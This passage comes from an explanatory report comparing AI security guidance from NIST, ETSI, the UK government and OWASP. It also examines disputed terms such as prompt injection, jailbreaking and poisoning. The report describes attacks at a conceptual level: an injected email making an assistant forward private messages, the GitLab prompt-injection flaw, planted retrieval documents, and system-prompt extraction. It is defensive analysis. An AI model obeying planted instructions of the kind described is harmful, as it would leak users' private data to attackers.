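These actions are sensible, and a company that had thought only about testing would learn from them that it also needs a plan for switching the assistant off. MS-2.7-007, which is more specific than most, covers both attacks on the system and attempts to use it against others, for example by asking it to write malicious code. The company should also test for model extraction, membership inference and "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to use as much energy or computing time as possible.

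The tags are a less reliable guide. In GV-1.6-003, NIST advises organisations to record the version of each system's underlying model and the system's known problems, using sources that include CVE. This would be very useful to a security team, but none of the action's five tags is for information security, so a team that filtered the list by that tag would miss it.

The working group's four subjects also strongly influenced the profile. NIST admits that the actions mainly address those subjects and that it left out some of the framework's subcategories. Content provenance appears even under Measure 2.7, where one of the nine actions is to survey users on whether they think content is authentic, and another is to measure the reliability of watermarks and similar techniques. These techniques help people recognise AI-generated images, but they would not stop an email assistant from forwarding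 private messages.

A few small errors remain in the final text. One action has a tag for "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks, and another's identifier has misplaced hyphens. These errors hardly affect human readers but could cause problems in software that sorts the actions. NIST may have missed them because of the deadline.

### How much risk is too much?

NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk in either the profile or the taxonomy. Govern 1.3 calls for organisations to match the amount of risk management to their own risk tolerance. NIST suggests in the profile that they set minimum thresholds a system must meet before release, but gives no figures. It also recommends a plan to halt any system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", without defining what is unacceptable.

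In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations on risk tolerance because they consider it "highly contextual" and dependent on the application. This is a good reason not to set a single limit for everyone. An error rate that would be harmless in a tool that suggests film titles could kill people in one that suggests drug doses. But a careless company can therefore choose a very high tolerance and still follow the framework. A customer can check whether the company has set a threshold, but cannot use NIST's text to show that it is too lax.

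NIST could avoid part of this problem by giving examples for particular uses. It might not be able to set one acceptable failure rate for all AI systems, but it could describe a reasonable limit for an assistant that can send email, or recommend that such an assistant always ask the user before sending.

The profile also gives little help with measurement. Under MS-2.7-007, a company that has an employee spend an afternoon pasting in prompts from the internet can report that it has done red-teaming, and so can a company that pays specialists to attack its system for a month. The difference matters for prompt injection because a short test may miss the rare prompts that get past a defence.

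NIST is more specific about bias. It names several sets of test questions, including the Winogender schemas (pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun), and standard measures of fairness. It also suggests checking a sample of real output by hand. In MS-2.13-001 it advises organisations to check whether their measurements capture what they are meant to, which is useful only to organisations that already have measurements.

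NIST explains this by saying that the science of measuring AI and its safety is "generally immature". It adds that developers reveal little about their training data, which makes some risks hard to estimate. This was a fair description in 2024, and an official test with little evidence behind it could have given companies false confidence. Still, NIST could have improved on MS-2.7-007 without a perfect test by advising companies to report how many attacks they tried, how skilled the testers were and how many attempts succeeded, so that others could judge the result.

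Musser and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2023, when they asked for test beds as well as standards. The profile is more detailed than the guidance they had seen, but their point still applies to much of it.

### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, after NIST had published the profile that the order called for. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, which was voluntary guidance that NIST could publish without a presidential order. It also did not affect the framework, which was older than the order and based on an act of Congress. NIST published the second edition of the taxonomy two months after the revocation.

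In practice, revoking the order meant that NIST no longer had an imposed deadline. The order had required NIST to finish the profile by a fixed date, and it did. NIST has set its own targets for the more detailed security guidance it has worked on since, and progress has been slower. The revocation may not have caused the delay, since the new projects are more technical and NIST has consulted on them at length.

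The order also led to SP 800-218A, which NIST finalised in July 2024. It adapts the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guidance for writing secure software, to generative AI and to large models that people could misuse. NIST identifies the security-critical parts of a model and describes good practices for protecting them. These parts include the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The document is mainly for organisations that build models, so it is of limited use to a company that only connects an existing model to its mailboxes.

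NIST also kept SP 800-218A after the revocation. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* page, updated in January 2026, still recommended the publication and described a plan to match its practices to the controls in SP 800-53.

### Control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, measures such as limiting what each user account can do. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations use it voluntarily. Because all these organisations already have staff and procedures for choosing and testing controls, NIST wants to secure AI systems with the same catalogue instead of creating a separate one.

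NIST plans to do this with overlays, which adapt the catalogue to one type of system. In an overlay, it can select the relevant controls, modify them, add advice on how to apply them and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, one existing control limits users and programs to the access they need. NIST could use an overlay to explain that an AI agent that summarises email should be able to read messages but not delete them. An auditor could check that much more easily than whether a company had managed its risks in line with its own tolerance.

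NIST (2025) announced the project on 14 August 2025 with a concept paper and a Slack channel for anyone who wanted to contribute. The paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of cooperating agents, and AI developers. NIST planned to release them one at a time, with the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

In January 2026, NIST's overlay for predictive AI was still an annotated outline. It was for organisations that use predictive AI or adapt it with further training, so it did not address chatbots or agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on the outline's structure, its level of detail and the controls it should include. Comments were due by 13 February to affect the first public draft, which had therefore already slipped. NIST does not appear to have finished any of the overlays by late 2026.

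The choice of predictive AI makes some sense because it is the more established technology, and Vassilev and colleagues had found that it still dominated industrial use. Security teams also know more about its weaknesses, so an overlay for it should be easier to write. But companies that give LLMs access to email and other tools have the least experience to draw on, and they will have to wait longer for an overlay.

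### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has also been adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and in December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of the result, the Cyber AI Profile. The Cybersecurity Framework is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework, and far more security teams know it because NIST wrote it for them.

The draft has three parts, which NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure is about protecting AI systems, Defend about using AI to protect other systems, and Thwart about stopping attackers who use AI. This division helps companies that may need only some of the parts. A firm that has banned AI from its offices can skip the first two, but it still needs Thwart because its employees will still receive phishing emails that criminals write with an LLM.

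SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 6,500 people contributed to the draft over a year through a community NIST set up. That figure seems to be the size of the community, and it is hard to know how many members influenced the text. Security professionals had mixed views of the result. Melissa Ruzzi of AppOmni, an application security company, told SiliconANGLE that the draft lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools. This was a significant omission at the end of 2025, three months after MITRE added its largest group of agent techniques to ATLAS. NIST's planned overlay for groups of agents could fill part of the gap, but it was at an earlier stage than the profile.

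The preliminary draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST intended to turn it into an initial public draft later that year. Three online working sessions in April and May covered the profile's contents, technical detail and ease of use. In August, Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*, on the first of the project's larger workshops, seven months after NIST had prepared material for the second. Patrick and Snyder work for MITRE, so NIST's and MITRE's work on AI overlaps in staff as well as subject.

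By November 2026 NIST had renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and still linked to the preliminary draft.

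## From British government guidance to a European standard at ETSI

NIST suggests actions and lets each organisation choose among them, whereas a company that claims to follow a formal standard has to meet all of its requirements. ETSI published such a standard for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), in December 2025. Most of its wording came from outside ETSI. The text began two years earlier as advice from British and American cybersecurity agencies. The British government turned that advice into a code of practice, which ETSI made into a Technical Specification and then a European Standard.

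### Advice from 18 countries

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA in the United States published the original text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023 with 21 other government bodies. The 23 agencies came from 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria and Japan. The guidelines credit 17 outside contributors, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Georgetown University policy centre that had helped run the 2022 workshop on attacks against AI. The agencies needed nobody else's approval and kept control of the text. The NCSC said that it and CISA would review it regularly.

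The guidelines consist of 17 pieces of advice on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies wrote them as descriptions of a company that already follows the advice, such as "You apply appropriate access controls to your APIs, models and data" (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). A developer can read this quickly, but an auditor could hardly use it to fail anyone, because it does not specify which controls are appropriate. The agencies also address nearly everything to the "provider" of an AI system. The company that trains a model and the company that builds an assistant on it may both be providers, so each could assume the other is responsible.

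### The British code

In May 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rewrote the advice as a draft code of 12 principles with numbered provisions. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* contained the draft and a plan to submit it to ETSI that September. The draft already used the vocabulary of standards bodies, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For most principles, it also named the people responsible, such as developers, who create an AI model or system, and system operators, who put it to use in an organisation.

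The government had stronger evidence that companies were unprepared than that attackers were harming them. A risk assessment it commissioned found 22 attacks on AI, only a few of them outside demonstrations. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47 per cent had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13 per cent were unsure.

Anyone could comment during the 12-week consultation, but the department decided what to change. It received 123 responses, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Of the 116 that answered the question about the plan for a code followed by a standard, 80 per cent supported it. Few responses came from the countries that would later have to adopt the result. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54 per cent were British and only 7 per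 cent, or about five, were from elsewhere in Europe.

In response, the department added a thirteenth principle to the code, on disposing of data and models. It renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians", because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. It also dropped some of the most specific provisions, including one calling for a review of security training material at least every six months. The draft had recommended red-teaming or other adversarial testing, but the final code requires security testing without specifying the kind, because some commenters found the testing provisions too detailed and there was no internationally agreed framework for red-teaming. The department rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety, which it considered out of scope.

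The department wrote that a majority of respondents thought the code was detailed enough, but the figure was 45 per cent, while 32 per cent disagreed and the rest did not know. People on both sides asked for more guidance. The department kept the code short and commissioned a separate implementation guide from the company Kainos. Keeping the guidance separate made the code easier to read, but a company can meet every requirement in the code without reading the guide.

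The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, so it did not require legislation.

### ETSI's committee on AI security

The UK government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. British officials also knew ETSI from leading work there on an earlier report about the supply of data for AI.

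That report came from ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing AI, which did mostly exploratory work. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* describes four reports from the group's final year, on deepfakes, the explanation of AI decisions, the security of computing platforms for AI, and a framework for demonstration projects. The group was interested in protecting AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST later divided its Cyber AI Profile into the same three areas.

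In December 2023 ETSI replaced the group with a technical committee. According to ETSI (2023), it did this so that it could contribute directly to formal requests for standards, including any that might accompany the European Union's planned AI Act. The committee elected Scott Cadzow as chair and took on 11 projects, including its first Technical Specification. The text of the committee's baseline standard, however, came from the British government, which is outside the EU.

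The committee could edit the British code freely and approve the result itself. It finished in mid-April 2025 and published the text as TS 104 223, with few changes to the requirements. ETSI (2025) changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added notes on how developers and system operators correspond to roles in the AI Act.

The British government had listed related publications as background beside most of the principles. ETSI's strangest change was to make 21 publications "normative", which in a standard means that readers need them to apply it. They included an old draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and an Australian introduction to AI. Taken literally, this would have made the specification almost impossible to follow.

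### The vote on the European Standard

The approval procedure for the European Standard ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 and involved national standards organisations from over 30 countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). These organisations then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

At this stage, ETSI corrected the reference list by making all 21 publications "informative", so a company no longer needs them in order to conform to the standard. ETSI also added a reference to TS 104 216, a separate specification on how to assess an AI system against the standard. These changes probably matter more to an auditor than any change to the requirements, whose wording is still almost identical to that of the British code.

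ETSI kept even some of the mistakes. It still explains that the category of end-users exists because "the voluntary Code" expects others to protect them, although the EN is not a code. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems, presumably meaning those affected indirectly. ETSI also seems to have swapped two cross-references. It sends readers to the clause on supply chains for details on securing data, and to the clause on infrastructure for provisions on open-source models, which that clause does not mention. These errors do little harm, but they suggest that the national organisations gave the text more authority without editing it closely.

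### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

In its announcement of the specification, ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles", meaning the numbered provisions, under the 13 main principles. In the EN, 49 of these provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | What the principles cover | Provisions with a "shall" | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
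| Secure design | Staff awareness; design for security; threats and risks; human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | Protecting assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Communication with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates; monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

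Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. This is a weakness because new attacks keep appearing and a hosted model can change after an application launches.

One mandatory provision covers AI systems that interact with other systems or data. Developers and system operators "shall ensure" that such a system's permissions are "only provided as required for functionality", and must also assess the risks. An auditor can check the permissions against the system's purpose. The provision is also one of the most useful against prompt injection.

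ETSI recommends that companies "use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". Only the testing is compulsory, so a company that relies on its own staff can still conform. Like NIST, ETSI leaves room for a superficial test, because it does not specify how many attacks the testers should try or how many may succeed.

### How the duty to keep logs changed

After an attack on an LLM application, investigators need to know what text the model received. The NCSC and CISA covered this in 2023 under the heading "Monitor your system's inputs", and gave separate advice on monitoring the system's behaviour. The British government combined both pieces of advice into Principle 12.

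| Date | Who should keep logs | Strength | What they should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The provider | Advice | Inputs, such as queries or prompts, in line with privacy requirements |
| May 2024 | System operators | "Should" | All inputs and outputs, in line with privacy requirements |
| January 2025 | System operators | "Shall" | "System and user actions" |
| December 2025 | System operators | "Shall" | "System and user actions" |

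The final wording requires operators to keep logs, which the earlier wording only recommended, but it is less clear about what the logs must contain. The UK government said it had "slightly amended" the provision because the words "inputs and outputs" had caused some confusion. It did not mention that logging had become a requirement or that it had removed the reference to privacy.

If a stranger's email got an assistant to forward private messages, an operator following the 2024 draft should have a log of the email, because it was an input to the AI system. An operator following the EN could record only that the user asked for a summary and that the assistant sent a message, and argue that it had logged the actions of both. An investigator would then see what happened but not the text that caused it. The EN's vaguer wording may be better for privacy, because a log of all inputs would contain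 a copy of every email the assistant read. But ETSI could have addressed the privacy concern by limiting how long operators keep the copies.

### How much of the standard concerns generative AI?

ETSI includes generative AI in the standard's scope, and its introduction gives indirect prompt injection as one reason AI security needs special attention. But none of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection, and the only two that mention prompts are about keeping records of them. ETSI recommends that companies consider attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's outputs. Researchers were studying all three before ChatGPT.

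By a rough count, only a third of the standard's provisions depend on something that ordinary software lacks, such as a trained model or training data. Most of the others are familiar security measures, such as keeping an inventory, planning for incidents and publishing a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. This is presumably deliberate, since ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. It is also sensible, because traditional software flaws accounted for most of the AI-related CVE records that Maugeri found.

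Some provisions on training data are useful additions to ordinary practice. ETSI recommends that developers record the address of each web page they use for training and when they copied it. If someone later discovers that an attacker altered a page during a particular week, the developers can check whether they have the poisoned version.

ETSI also covers access to training data, which Harang found missing from OWASP's entry on poisoning. But British officials had weakened the main provision before it reached ETSI. The UK government's draft required companies to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models and data. The EN requires them to evaluate their existing controls and "identify appropriate measures". To insist that a company act on what it identified, an auditor might have to rely on other provisions, such as the one requiring separate environments for development.

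Companies building chatbots may get more help from ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128. Four of the five example uses ETSI names involve LLMs, including a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments. The fifth is a fraud detection system. The guide therefore contains much of the advice tailored to generative AI, but the EN does not make that advice compulsory.

### Risks the standard leaves to companies

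The EN does not set an acceptable level of risk. System operators have to apply controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", and can take cost into account. A careless company therefore has much the same freedom to accept risk as under NIST's framework, although it still has to meet the EN's other requirements.

ETSI also offers no solution to prompt injection, but it requires developers to tell system operators about threats that developers cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. A company with an email assistant would have to warn its employees that a stranger's message might control the assistant. This is better than implying that the problem has a fix, but employees can do little about it if their job requires them to use the assistant. The restrictions on the assistant's permissions will protect them more than the warning.

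### The AI Act and the other standards

EN 304 223 does not appear to be a harmonised standard, so a company cannot use it to show that a product satisfies EU law. ETSI lists the AI Act only as an informative reference and includes no annex matching its provisions to the law. Estonia's standards organisation, EVS, adopted the standard at the end of December 2025. EVS's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations.

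ETSI's publicity makes the connection with the law sound closer. In May 2026 ETSI wrote that EN status meant "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act". It has also published TR 104 065, which maps the standard to the Act. The mapping may show a company which parts of its security work are relevant to the law, but the company would still have to demonstrate compliance separately.

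JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, develops the standards intended to support the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are the two organisations besides ETSI that the EU recognises as makers of European Standards. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21's scope includes all of AI, and its standards are meant primarily to support EU legislation. By February 2024, ETSI's committee had asked JTC 21 to collaborate (Cadzow, 2024), and ETSI credits JTC 21's experts with helping to align the EN with other European work. In May 2026, five months after publishing its own standard, ETSI still said that JTC 21's standards "will underpin" the Act.

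ISO/IEC 27090 is a separate international project on security threats to AI systems. The EN references neither it nor any JTC 21 standard, so a company that conforms to the EN cannot assume that it also conforms to them.

The OWASP AI Exchange has a part in all three efforts. Its volunteers publish their own advice and have also supplied text for ISO/IEC 27090 and for JTC 21's work. In the EN, ETSI cites the AI Exchange under ten of the 13 principles, more than any other source. It cites the NCSC's guidelines under seven and the mitigations in MITRE's ATLAS under five, but does not cite OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. The citations direct readers to related advice and are not evidence that ETSI took its wording from the AI Exchange. The British government had already chosen most of these citations for its code.

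## Disputes over terms

Some disputes over names affected security, but others were largely about taste. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications, but none of ETSI's 72 provisions mentions it. In CWE, MITRE treats prompt injection as an attack that exploits a developer's mistake, and lists the mistake under another name. The name a company chooses affects where it looks for advice and which team it expects to do the work.

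### One GitLab flaw in five vocabularies

In February 2025, GitLab published CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the enterprise edition of its software development platform. According to CIRCL's database, an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, a bug report or task that only some users may read. GitLab rated its severity medium, 6.4 out of 10, and CISA recorded no known attacks.

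The public record does not show whether the injection was direct or indirect, and GitLab restricts access to the detailed reports. But the severity score is for an attack that requires an ordinary account and some action by another user. This fits an indirect attack, in which the attacker leaves text where an AI feature will read it, and someone with access to the private issue then uses that feature.

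| Vocabulary | Closest match | What it suggests GitLab should do |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 list | LLM01, Prompt Injection | Build safeguards into the system prompt and the handling of input |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | Choose from a set of mitigations, none of them compulsory |
| CWE | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Clean the input and separate it from the developer's instructions |
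| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), if somebody else planted the text | Limit the damage that a successful injection can do |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No class, but a requirement to give systems only the permissions they need | Reduce the AI feature's access |

OWASP, MITRE and NIST agree on what the attacker did but differ on the remedy. MITRE calls prompt injection an "attack-oriented term" and names its own entry after the developer's mistake, which makes whoever built the prompt responsible for the flaw. It rates cleaning user input as highly effective. In NIST's report, Vassilev and colleagues are less hopeful about stopping every injection. They suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted material only through a well-defined interface.

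The NIST advice suits a product like GitLab's better, because people write issues in ordinary sentences, which a filter cannot reliably clean. ETSI's requirement is useful but incomplete, because a user who asks for a summary of a private issue wants the model to read it. GitLab would also have to stop a model that has read a stranger's text from sending private content anywhere the stranger can see it.

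GitLab chose the CWE-1427 label, although MITRE's caution about indirect injection may apply here. MITRE does not name an alternative. GitLab had reserved the CVE number in April 2024, more than seven months before CWE-1427 existed. If it had published the record then, it would have had no label for prompt injection. Customers were told only to install a fixed version, and the public record contains no explanation of how GitLab repaired the software.

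### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling jailbreaking "prompt injection". The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the definitions Willison preferred. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer, and an attack that doesn't join trusted and untrusted text is not prompt injection. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters in the model itself.

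Under these definitions, different parties are responsible for the two problems. A model's developer can train it to refuse when a user asks it to play a character with no rules. A recruiter who uses the model to score CVs cannot retrain it, but can have a person read each application before a candidate is hired, in case the CV contains a hidden instruction.

*LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, the Japanese version of the 2025 entry by OWASP's volunteers, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker makes the model ignore its safety rules entirely. There is a good case for grouping the two, since both attacks consist of text, one message can do both, and a developer new to malicious input may not need two entries. The entry recommends safeguards in the application against prompt injection, but says that preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates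 to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

Even specialists disagreed about the terms. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admitted to always having considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, until a discussion on X changed Schulhoff's mind. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, the discussion began when Goodside demonstrated an attack using invisible text and another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as distinct, but notes that attackers can use either to help with the other. MITRE's CWE-1427 cites both IBM's page and OWASP's entry, although they disagree about whether jailbreaking is distinct from prompt injection.

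NIST moved closer to Willison's position between the two editions of its taxonomy. In January 2024 it used "direct prompt injection" for attacks by a system's own user, and defined a jailbreak as a use of prompt injection to get around a model's safety features. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues called all such attacks "direct prompting attacks". They defined a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around limits on a model's output, and direct prompt injection as one that exploits the way an application adds the user's text to more trusted instructions. The new terms can describe a jailbreak of a model with no system prompt, where there is nothing to inject text into.

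NIST also replaced its category of "abuse", which had covered attackers who use indirect injection to make a system serve their own purposes. The new category, "misuse", covers attempts to get around restrictions set by the system's owner. If an attacker plants text that makes a chatbot send people to a fake login page, NIST now classifies the attack as an integrity violation.

The correction is incomplete. "Abuse" is still one of the document's keywords, and Vassilev and colleagues still write "direct prompt injection" when they discuss how to prevent jailbreaks. In the index, the identifier for direct prompting attacks is still named "Prompt Injection", so a toolmaker who relies on the identifiers cannot distinguish direct prompting attacks from prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues also define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's user, but later list jailbreaking as a technique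 for indirect injection, where the attacker is someone else.

This dispute had practical consequences. OpenAI does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, so the choice of word can determine where a researcher has to send a report. It can also affect a company's priorities. A shop may not care whether somebody can persuade its chatbot to swear, and may leave jailbreaks to the model's developer. If its staff also call indirect injection a jailbreak, they may ignore it too, even though the chatbot can read customers' orders.

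Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* goes further and blames the confusion for several breaches in 2025, citing flaws in the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Promptfoo sells tools for testing AI applications, and its claim is hard to establish, because even a developer who fully understood the difference would have had no complete defence against prompt injection. Willison's definitions are still the better guide to who should act, but OWASP's grouping does little harm to a developer who also reads the remedies.

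### Hallucination or confabulation?

NIST's profile uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination. It is reasonable to object that "hallucination" makes a machine sound human, since a hallucination is a false perception and a model that invents a court case has not perceived anything. "Confabulation" may be a closer comparison, but it also compares the model to a human mind, because psychologists use the word for people who fill gaps in their memory with false details that they believe.

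The argument for "hallucination" is that developers already know the word. MITRE uses it in the names of ATLAS techniques. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives both terms, as "hallucination/confabulation". The main problem with the disagreement is that someone who searches NIST's profile for "hallucination" may miss the relevant actions. The choice of term doesn't change who should fix the problem or how, so it is a matter of taste.

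OWASP's own change of title from Overreliance to Misinformation mattered more, because it moved the focus away from the user. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from an application security company, the latest edition puts more emphasis on false output that another program acts on. Telling users to be more sceptical would not help when a program acts on an answer before anyone has read it, so the developer has to add a check between the model's answer and the action.

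### Planted text in a retrieval database

People may use the term "data poisoning" even when an attacker has not touched the model's training data. For example, an attacker might add a document to the database of policy documents that a company's chatbot uses to answer questions. The document might contain a false statement, such as a refund limit of $50,000, or an instruction to recommend the attacker's website.

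Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training. They therefore classify "knowledge base poisoning" as a form of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads while in use. The name is confusing, since the technique falls outside their own definition of poisoning. One of their examples is Phantom, a method for writing a single document that can make a retrieval system serve several of an attacker's aims.

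OWASP defines data poisoning more broadly, as the manipulation of data for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding. The planted document could therefore be data poisoning, because the company converts it into embeddings so the chatbot can find it. It could also belong under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. SC Media, in a series explaining OWASP's list, calls data poisoning perhaps the most insidious risk under that heading. The broad definition is useful because some of the same precautions, such as checking where material came from and restricting who can change it, apply to both training data and retrieval databases.

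The distinction matters most after an attack. The company can delete the planted document, and the chatbot will no longer retrieve it. But if a model has already been trained on the same text, deleting the source does not change the model. Harang knew of no good remedy for a model trained on bad data other than retraining it from scratch and distributing new weights. A team that reads "poisoning" in an incident report and starts planning to retrain could waste a lot of money if the problem is in its document database. NIST's definition makes this mistake less likely.

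The term "injection" can also mislead people if it makes the attack sound like a single bad message. Invicti points out that text injected into a retrieval database or an agent's memory can affect every later conversation that draws on it. Responders have to find the stored text as well as end the conversation where someone noticed the problem.

Harang's distinction, between attackers who want the model to repeat false material and those who want to control its output precisely, is more useful for prevention. If models reliably ignored instructions in retrieved text, the instruction to recommend a website would fail, but the false refund limit would still work because the chatbot is supposed to repeat what the policy documents say. The company would still need to control who can add documents and to check important facts against another source. The dispute therefore affects both prevention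 and repair. A security team would do better to record where the text was stored and what it was meant to do than to argue over a single label.

### Excessive agency and least privilege

OWASP defines Excessive Agency as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions in response to unexpected or manipulated LLM output, regardless of what caused the model to malfunction. A mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages has too much functionality if it can delete them, too many permissions if it can read other people's mail, and too much autonomy if it sends replies without asking the user.

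Harang's alternative title, "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", names a practice that security teams already know how to apply and auditors know how to check. It also makes clear what a developer should do. "Agency" may suggest that the problem is a quality of the model, although the developer decides which functions and accounts the model can use.

The older term, least privilege, does not fully cover autonomy. An assistant that sends email needs permission to send it, so it can satisfy least privilege and still send a disastrous message before anyone has read it. Asking the user to confirm the message, as Zapier's plugin came to do, reduces that risk without removing the permission.

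Companies can use OWASP's term, "excessive agency", and still follow the older principle of least privilege. Google does both in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, where it says mitigation relies heavily on least privilege. It tells developers to limit an LLM's tools and permissions and to have a person approve every high-impact operation. Developers might not infer the need for approval from Harang's preferred title alone, but they would probably find it in the text. Harang advised readers to think "least privilege" as they read OWASP's entry. The two sides mostly disagreed about the best heading for advice they both accepted.

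### From system prompts to hidden context

The name "System Prompt Leakage" was a more serious problem because it pointed developers towards the wrong fix. OWASP warned in the 2025 entry that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, without seeing the exact wording. Harang thought the discussion was decent but the name misleading, and summed up the danger as "the risk isn't the prompt leaking, it's thinking it won't". Harang advised treating system prompts as public and publishing them. Harang also wanted the entry's fourth recommendation, to enforce security controls outside the LLM, to come first.

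The leak itself is arguably harmful. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction among attacks on privacy, and note that companies can regard prompts as commercial secrets because some take considerable expertise to write. A competitor that copies such a prompt benefits from that work, even if the prompt contains no passwords and controls no permissions. But they also report that a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60 per cent of prompts in some tests, so a company would be unwise to depend on secrecy, even though it may have good reasons to want it.

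OWASP (2026) posted its next edition on 3 August 2026 and renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure. The entry covers much more than the system prompt. According to Invicti, hidden context includes descriptions of the tools a model can use, policy text the application retrieves, and anything else the model receives but the user cannot see. This is an improvement for agents, because a description of an internal payment tool could help an attacker misuse that tool even if the system prompt contains nothing sensitive.

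OWASP also changed how it rates the harm, and now treats exposure as something that makes other attacks easier, with a severity from informational to critical. This would help with cases like the system prompt leak in REMS, which VulnCheck rated as medium. An analyst would now rate the leak by what the text lets an attacker do next. A prompt containing only an instruction to be polite would rate much lower than one containing a working password.

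The new title only partly answers Harang's objection. "Exposure", like "leakage", still suggests that the main task is to keep the text hidden, while OWASP tells developers to assume attackers can discover it. The older term "security by obscurity", which means relying on secrecy for protection, describes the mistake more accurately. There is no evidence that Harang's review prompted the change, and the growth of agents is enough to explain the wider scope.

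### Red teaming

Security testers traditionally use "red teaming" to mean an authorised exercise in which people imitate a real attack on an organisation. They might send phishing emails, steal a password or enter a building, depending on what the organisation has agreed to. The defenders often do not know in advance, because one purpose is to test whether they notice and respond.

AI developers use "red teaming" for a much wider range of tests. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse, often with adversarial methods. Under this definition, a chemist who checks whether a chatbot will help with a weapon is red teaming, even if the chemist uses an ordinary account and the exercise doesn't test anyone's ability to detect an intruder. Vassilev and colleagues also describe automated red teaming,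 in which one model writes attacks, another receives them and a third judges the answers. Once someone has set this up, it can run without human involvement.

The two kinds of test would reveal different things about the GitLab flaw. An AI developer might send thousands of injections to the model behind the feature and count how many it follows. A traditional red team would try to read the private issue by any route, including a stolen password or a missing permission check. It might discover that GitLab's staff would not notice the theft, which the developer's test could not show. But with a few weeks and a single target, it would probably try far fewer prompts and might miss an unusual one that works.

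The wider meaning of "red-teaming" is well justified, because a model can give dangerous advice to an ordinary user without anyone breaking into anything. Testing in the older sense is better for finding out whether an organisation could withstand a determined attacker. If a company reports only that it has "red-teamed" a chatbot, a hospital buying it might assume that testers tried to steal patient records through it, when they had only checked whether it would give offensive answers.

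This confusion has already affected the standards. The British government dropped red-teaming from its code partly because there was no agreed framework. Vassilev and colleagues add that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find. A buyer therefore needs to know what the testers were trying to achieve and how much access and time they had, whatever the supplier calls the test.

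## The divide between AI security and AI safety

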